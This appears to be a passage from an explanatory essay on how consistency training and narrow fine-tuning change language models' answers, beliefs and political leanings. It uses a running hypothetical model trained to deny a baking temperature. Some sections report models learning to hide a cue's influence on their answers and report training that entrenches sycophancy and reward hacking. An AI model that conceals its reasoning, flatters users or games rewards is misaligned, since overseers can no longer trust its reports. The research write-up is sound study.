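When answers to linked questions conflict, developers also have to decide which answer should change. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a case satisfies each rule in a set and whether it satisfies the whole set. Fine-tuning on consistent examples didn't carry over well to new cases, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. They rewarded whole-set verdicts that were consistent with the original model's single-rule verdicts, and penalised changes to the single-rule verdicts. This makes sense if the single-rule verdicts are more reliable. With the cake model,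 a developer would have to choose whether to change the denial or the recipes.

### Whether the training repairs beliefs or only answers

The best-known method, *bias-augmented consistency training*, trains a model to give the same answer it gave to a plain question when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion. A variant trains the model to match its internal activations across the two prompts instead of its words. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the first method defended better against prompts designed to get around safety training, while the second had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

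Training on whole answers can also teach a model not to mention a cue, because the answer to the plain question never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* on two models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Training made the models' answers more consistent on the kind of cue it used. But when a cue still changed an answer, both models mentioned its influence much less often than before training, which made that influence harder to detect.

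Their alternative rewards only how often the model follows the cue. If a share *p*ₓ of the answers follow the cue when it is present, and a share *p*_ref match it when it is absent, then each answer to the cued question earns

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x),$$

where *T* is 1 if that answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The model can write whatever it likes about the cue. On kinds of cue that were new to the models, this method reduced cue-following at least as well as the older one and didn't make the models significantly less open about it. On the cue used in training, the larger model did become less open.

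Both methods treat the model's answer to the plain question as the standard, which is a problem if that answer is already faulty. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately given bad habits. Reward hacking usually became rarer, falling by an average of 48.5 percentage points with bias-augmented training and 55.2 with the version that matches activations. But sycophancy became more common, rising by 10.0 and 18.8 points respectively. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy.

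Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each habit is. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, so training their answers to agree with one another tended to weaken the habit. Their sycophantic models followed one pattern of praise and approval, which the training reinforced. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with the same methods because they started from ordinary models, which usually answered plain questions honestly. The harm also occurred mainly in models without chat training. For Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in these models and hardly changed in the chat versions.

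A thoroughly trained denial resembles a stable habit. Suppose the cake model gives 450°F when asked in Fahrenheit but the equivalent of 350°F when asked in Celsius. Consistency training that uses the Fahrenheit answer as the standard would probably spread the error to Celsius, while using the Celsius answer would probably remove it. Either way, the training would make the answers match by copying one of them, without giving the model any reason for that answer.

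To find out whether the belief also changed, a researcher would need tests that the consistency training didn't cover. Elazar and colleagues ran one such test on BERT and found that their more consistent model did no better than the original on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions. For the cake model, the researcher could train only on rewordings of the direct question, then check the smart oven's settings file and a truth probe. If those still indicated 350°F, the training would have made the denial more uniform but left the old belief in place.

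## How a trained position spreads to other opinions and to the model's view of itself

Consistency tests compare a model's answers to the same question or to logically linked questions. Training can also change its answers to logically unrelated questions. Suppose the cake model is trained to say that the old advice of 350°F is wrong, and it then starts recommending raw milk. Oven temperatures imply nothing about milk, but people who dismiss one piece of standard kitchen advice may often dismiss others, and the model's training data includes a great deal of their writing.

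### Spread by logic and spread by association

A change spreads by *logic* when the model also revises the claims that depend on it, as should happen when a fact is edited. It spreads by *association* when the model gives other answers that tend to accompany the trained one, whether or not they follow from it.

A trained position likely spreads in part through the model's inferences about who would hold it. A model predicts text better if it can infer who is writing, and someone who argues for lower taxes on capital probably has predictable views on prisons too. A model that learns to argue for lower taxes may therefore infer what kind of person argues this way and adopt that person's other views. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, mentions a model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act in general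 as if it were living in the 19th century.

The two kinds of spread can be hard to tell apart. Opposition to a carbon tax and to rent control may come from the same premise about markets, so a model that changes its position on both could be reasoning consistently. The clearest evidence of association is spread between subjects that share no plausible premise.

### Early experiments with political answers

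For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, and answer each one once from the left and once from the right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from a single subject, after removing questions that touched on any of the others. Both models moved in the trained direction on most of the other subjects. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science.

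Training Llama 2 on just 100 answers about gender shifted its views on race and the economy, and 1,000 answers still had a clear effect when Chen and colleagues mixed them with 52,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4 marked the models' answers, so the models might only have picked up partisan phrases that GPT-4 could recognise. To check this, the researchers gave the models the Political Compass test, the 62 propositions that Röttger and colleagues also used, and scored it by the test's own method. They found the same shifts.

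Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the six subjects, they trained a left-leaning copy and a right-leaning copy. They then measured how differently each neuron, a single computing unit, behaved in the two copies over *T* tokens of text:

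$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(t) - a_i^{\text{left}}(t)\right)^2}.$$

Here *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the activity of neuron *i* at token *t*. About 4.35% of neurons scored highly on all six subjects, and the researchers called these *general political neurons*. About 0.65% scored highly on only some subjects. Copying the general neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on all subjects, while copying the other neurons' activity mainly affected answers on the subjects where those neurons scored highly.

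Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects by an average of 20% and left the intended change intact. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons are at best part of the explanation. The result also doesn't show whether the spread is logical, because a shared neuron could represent a premise such as distrust of government just as well as a political identity.

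### Two hundred answers about economics

One might expect a model trained on openly partisan answers to become partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether training on dry, defensible answers about one technical subject would have the same effect, which they call *ideological generalisation*.

The researchers used 200 questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, always in academic prose and without mentioning parties or politicians. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All three sets of answers passed OpenAI's check for harmful training data, and the researchers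 trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

They then asked the copies about other subjects, and a judging model scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). Each model answered a question *n* times, and the shift on that question is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - v_i\right),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the score of the trained copy's *i*th answer and *v*ᵢ the score of the original model's. Negative numbers are moves to the right. These are some of the averages:

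| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Leisure and aesthetics | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
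| Hobbies, games and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The slanted copies moved in the expected direction on all ten of the weightier subjects tested. They usually moved less on everyday preferences, and barely moved on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. GPT-4.1's score on school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point, so general damage doesn't explain the shifts.

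The right-leaning result is harder to interpret because the balanced copy ended up slightly further right than the right-leaning copy. On the Political Compass test's economic scale, where negative numbers are to the left, the original model scored −8.4, the right-leaning copy −4.0 and the balanced copy −3.5. Some of the shift may come from training on academic economics, whatever its slant. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B, the balanced answers again moved the model further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning ones did (−0.04), although on a multiple-choice test of the same model the right-leaning answers moved it further, as expected. The left-leaning result is easier to interpret because the balanced answers moved both models to the right.

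Extreme answers are also a poor guide to political direction. The researchers asked each copy 85 leading questions about far-right views and 85 about far-left views, and scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. On the far-right questions, the original model scored 0.09, while the right-leaning and balanced copies both scored 0.28. On the far-left questions, the original scored 0.11 and the right-leaning copy scored 0.31. Training in an academic style seems to have made these copies more likely to go along with leading questions from either side.

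### Training compared with examples in a prompt

The original model might already associate these economic views with views on other subjects. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five of the training answers in its system prompt and told it to continue with the same style and values on every topic. This prompt produced most of the shift that training had produced on new economics questions.

On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted answers by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.20 from training. Right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift, and they moved answers on criminal justice to the left. The researchers suggest that developers use examples in a prompt to preview, with little compute, where training will push a model. Their figures support this for the left-leaning answers, but for the right-leaning ones the preview would have missed most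 of the effect.

Diluting the data had a similarly uneven effect. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary questions and answers halved the left-leaning shift and almost eliminated the right-leaning one. The researchers point out that GPT-4.1 leaned left from the start, so the right-leaning training had more to overcome.

### From musical taste to criminal justice

Views on tax and prisons could both rest on a belief in individual responsibility, but a premise that connects prisons with country music is much harder to find. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that preferred country, and another on answers to the same questions that preferred hip-hop, pop and indie. The copy trained to prefer country moved to the political right by 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. The other copy moved left by 0.20 on criminal justice and 0.13 on the environment.

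None of the answers discuss policy, but a few hint at values. One recommends old songs for children because the lyrics "aren't filthy". Even so, this result is the study's best evidence for spread by association.

Another copy learned to talk about classical music like a snobbish professor. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and slightly left on the environment (+0.08). The model might have been imitating a particular kind of person, since a general shift to the right wouldn't have moved it left on the environment.

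Some of the spread doesn't depend on the model imitating a type of person. The researchers asked both copies about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or whether to stir clockwise. The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%, and the left-leaning copy chose right over left 36% of the time, down from 45%. Conservative economists aren't known for preferring starboard, so imitating one wouldn't explain the first shift. The model had probably connected the political and physical senses of "left" and "right", and its choices between east and west didn't change.

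### Food safety and dangerous delusions

The experiment closest to the cake example used 100 questions about food safety. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of the model on scientific answers, one on accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, and one on pseudoscience, including advice to trust your senses over a thermometer. They then wrote 40 messages in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as giving up insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes. A judging model scored each reply from 0 (endorsing the delusion) to 1 (correcting it).

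The original model scored 0.74. Training on scientific answers raised the score to 0.82, while training on answers with a wellness tone lowered it to 0.58 and training on pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10. Part of the last drop may reflect general damage to the model, because that copy's score on school mathematics also fell, from 94.6% to 78.4%.

The wellness copy is more informative because it kept its mathematical ability and its training answers were accurate, so it can't have learned to accept falsehoods from false examples. The tone of those answers, or the attitudes that usually accompany that tone, must have made the copy more accommodating. The drop also occurred outside health advice. A copy trained on right-leaning answers to practical business questions scored 0.51, while the one trained on right-leaning academic economics scored 0.82.

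So the wording of a denial matters to the developer of the cake model, as well as its content. "Tests show that 450°F works better" and "the experts have been fooling you about 350°F" reject the same conclusion, but they sound like they come from very different people.

### Sports teams and a less coherent shift

The associations researchers expect don't always appear. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples that asked for its favourite sports team and gave a team name as the answer. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative. To test this, Terry registered nine questions in advance that asked the model to rate its support for issues such as abortion or gun rights from 0 to 9.

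Both copies changed their answers noticeably, but in much the same way. They became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and often gave abortion the highest rating. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while both copies often rated theirs at 0.

Terry then asked the copies to explain some of their most unusual ratings, 50 times each. Some responses supported the rating, while others gave a different number as the intended one, argued for the opposite view, or were nonsense. For example, the southern copy had rated gay marriage 1 out of 9, but one of its explanations was that marriage equality is a human right. These ratings seem to reflect instability more than a new set of opinions.

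The training may also have taught both copies something simpler than regional loyalty, namely to express opinions of any kind. The original model usually prefaced its explanations by denying that it had opinions, while every training example stated a preference. Training a third copy to name a favourite colour would help show whether the sports content mattered. The split between the two regions may also be a weak signal, because much of the South is on the coast. GPT-4.1 had more evidence to use in the music answers, since many of them included reasons.

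### Reactions written from a belief about the self

Political labels make it easy to guess where a shift will spread. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their predictions in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of human thinking, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a few core beliefs about oneself shape a person's immediate reactions, rules for living, ways of coping, attention, memory and explanations of events.

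The researchers chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The questions were only about immediate thoughts ("What went through your mind?"), and words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers trained a separate version of each of ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for each belief.

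They tested these versions with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinicians who didn't know the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief. The models wrote nothing. Their choice was the reply with the highest average log probability per token. For a reply made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, in the situation *c*, this is

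$$\frac{\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c)}{n}.$$

The analysis used the five parts of the questionnaire that the training hadn't covered: core beliefs, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. With six replies to choose from, the models picked any given belief 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training, they picked the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, and the increase appeared in all five parts in every model.

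Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- *Any fine-tuning on such conversations might have this effect.* Versions trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events chose each belief less often than the version trained on it, in all 18 comparisons in each of three models.
- *The questionnaire might resemble the training data.* Removing the most similar items changed the results by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked.
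- *A few revealing sentences might give the belief away.* In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the half of the sentences that revealed it least still produced a shift of 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the other half.
- *The models might just have become gloomier or more cheerful.* When a model chose a reply of the trained mood, it picked the exact belief about half the time, where choosing equally among the three would give a third. The exception was "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" even more.

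### "I don't know" from a model that knows

The researchers also predicted effects on unrelated tasks. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and added the option "I don't know". Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On the questions that both got right, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did (20.3% compared with 3.6% in Qwen3-8B).

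Copying from the training data doesn't explain this, because the phrase "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies and in five of the "worthless" ones, which had a smaller effect. But the ratio compares two trained versions, so it doesn't show how much each differs from the original model.

As predicted, the "worthless" versions in every set of models were also 7 to 15 points less likely than the "worthy" ones to state a need of their own. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and versions with positive beliefs were more willing, rather than less, to accept an unfair division in a negotiation.

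Given the abstention result, a developer testing a rejection has reason to be careful when the model says it doesn't know something. If it says it doesn't know the right oven temperature, it may have lost the fact or it may have learned to doubt itself.

### The same sentences as someone else's thoughts

Wu and colleagues then changed how the training data presented the sentences. They appeared as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a man called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record (a written log used in therapy), or as examples on a therapy worksheet. These are the resulting shifts in percentage points:

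| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The models learned the sentences about equally well in each form, so poor learning doesn't explain the differences. The word "I" doesn't explain them either, since the first-person thought record had less effect than the report about Sam. The effect seems to depend most on whether the model produces the sentences as its own side of a conversation. But even the worksheets produced more than half of the effect, so labelling a statement as an example doesn't stop a model from absorbing the attitude behind it.

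After training on their own replies, the models changed their judgements about Sam, and about a person called Jordan who never appeared in the data, nearly as much as their judgements about themselves. They may therefore have learned something closer to "people are incapable" than "I am incapable".

### Training a model to deny that it has feelings

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that major AI companies train their models to deny having consciousness, feelings or real preferences, and it measures these denials in 115 models. It reports that the models most prone to denial avoid the vocabulary of consciousness but still favour related themes, such as erasure and in-between spaces. It concludes that training has suppressed the words but left the underlying ideas in place.

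That conclusion needs more support. The models differ in many ways besides how they talk about consciousness, and a liking for stories about erasure isn't evidence that a model represents itself as conscious. The paper also calls the denials misrepresentation, but they may be true. Researchers can check the cake model's claims about temperature against a known answer, but they have no such answer for whether a model has feelings.

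In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used reinforcement learning on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked 90 questions, such as whether the model fears death, and the original model graded the answers for human-like expression. They rewarded one version for expressing feelings and reversed the reward for the other, which learned to give cold denials.

Most differences between the two versions on standard tests were small. The versions that denied feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points higher on a test of common misconceptions. When a user suggested an answer, those versions were right 0.2 to 1.6 points less often, though the smallest of these gaps was within the variation between training runs.

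These comparisons can't isolate the effect of denial, because a difference between the two versions could come from either one moving away from the original. Ishikawa and colleagues chose this design because almost any extra training lowers test scores, and they wanted that loss to affect both versions equally. The original models had probably learned to deny feelings already, so the reversed reward would have had little to change. The tests also didn't cover opinions that might accompany a denial of feelings, such as whether people owe anything to animals or machines. A better experiment would start from a model with no training on the subject, teach one copy to deny feelings and another to deny something unrelated, and compare their other opinions.

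### Belief, character or manner of speaking

A model whose opinions shift after narrow training may have adopted new beliefs, a new character or just a new way of talking. If it has only learned a way of talking, the shift should vanish when the answer leaves no room for style. Graham and colleagues tested this with 159 pairs of opposing statements, matched on average for length, emotional intensity and assertiveness, from which the model chose by letter. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning statement 70% of the time, the copy trained on right-leaning economics 42% and the left-leaning copy 86%. (These figures average over both orders of presentation. Training had also strengthened the right-leaning copy's preference for whichever option came first, which exaggerated the shift in an earlier version of the test.)

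The style of the answers still affects the size of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's friendly tone but kept the arguments the same, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 on the right and from 0.20 to 0.16 on the left.

The questionnaire results are more vulnerable to this objection. Wu and colleagues measured how much the trained models favoured each reply when asked only to "Say something", and subtracted that from the questionnaire scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so most of the original shift was a general preference for certain sentences. This doesn't rule out something like a belief, since a person with a low opinion of themselves might also say such things in every situation, but a verbal habit would produce the same result. The extra "I don't know" answers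 are harder to explain as a habit.

The idea that training created a character explains the professor's mixed opinions well. It also fits a finding by Wu and colleagues that describing a belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 cases. If the training did create a character, the model doesn't drop it when the setting changes. The system prompt used in training described the models as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, but they kept 44% to 88% of the shift with a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt. Someone who thinks a chatbot is always playing a character could reply that the training changed its default character.

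The case that the models hold beliefs is the least complete. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that fits the theory's description of a belief, and they didn't test whether the models would give it up when shown evidence against it. Graham and colleagues leave open the cause of the political shifts and suggest looking inside the models for a single identity that might produce them.

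If the cake model began to recommend raw milk, a researcher could adapt the test with the pastry chef's novel by asking for a scene in which a competent food scientist gives advice, and for the control program for a dairy. A model that had only taken on a contrarian's voice should have the scientist recommend pasteurised milk and include pasteurisation in the program. If it left pasteurisation out of both, the change would look much more like a belief. The researcher would notice the problem only if the control claims included some that a person who scoffs at 350°F would also scoff at. Asking about the boiling point of water probably wouldn't reveal it, because hardly anyone disputes that.
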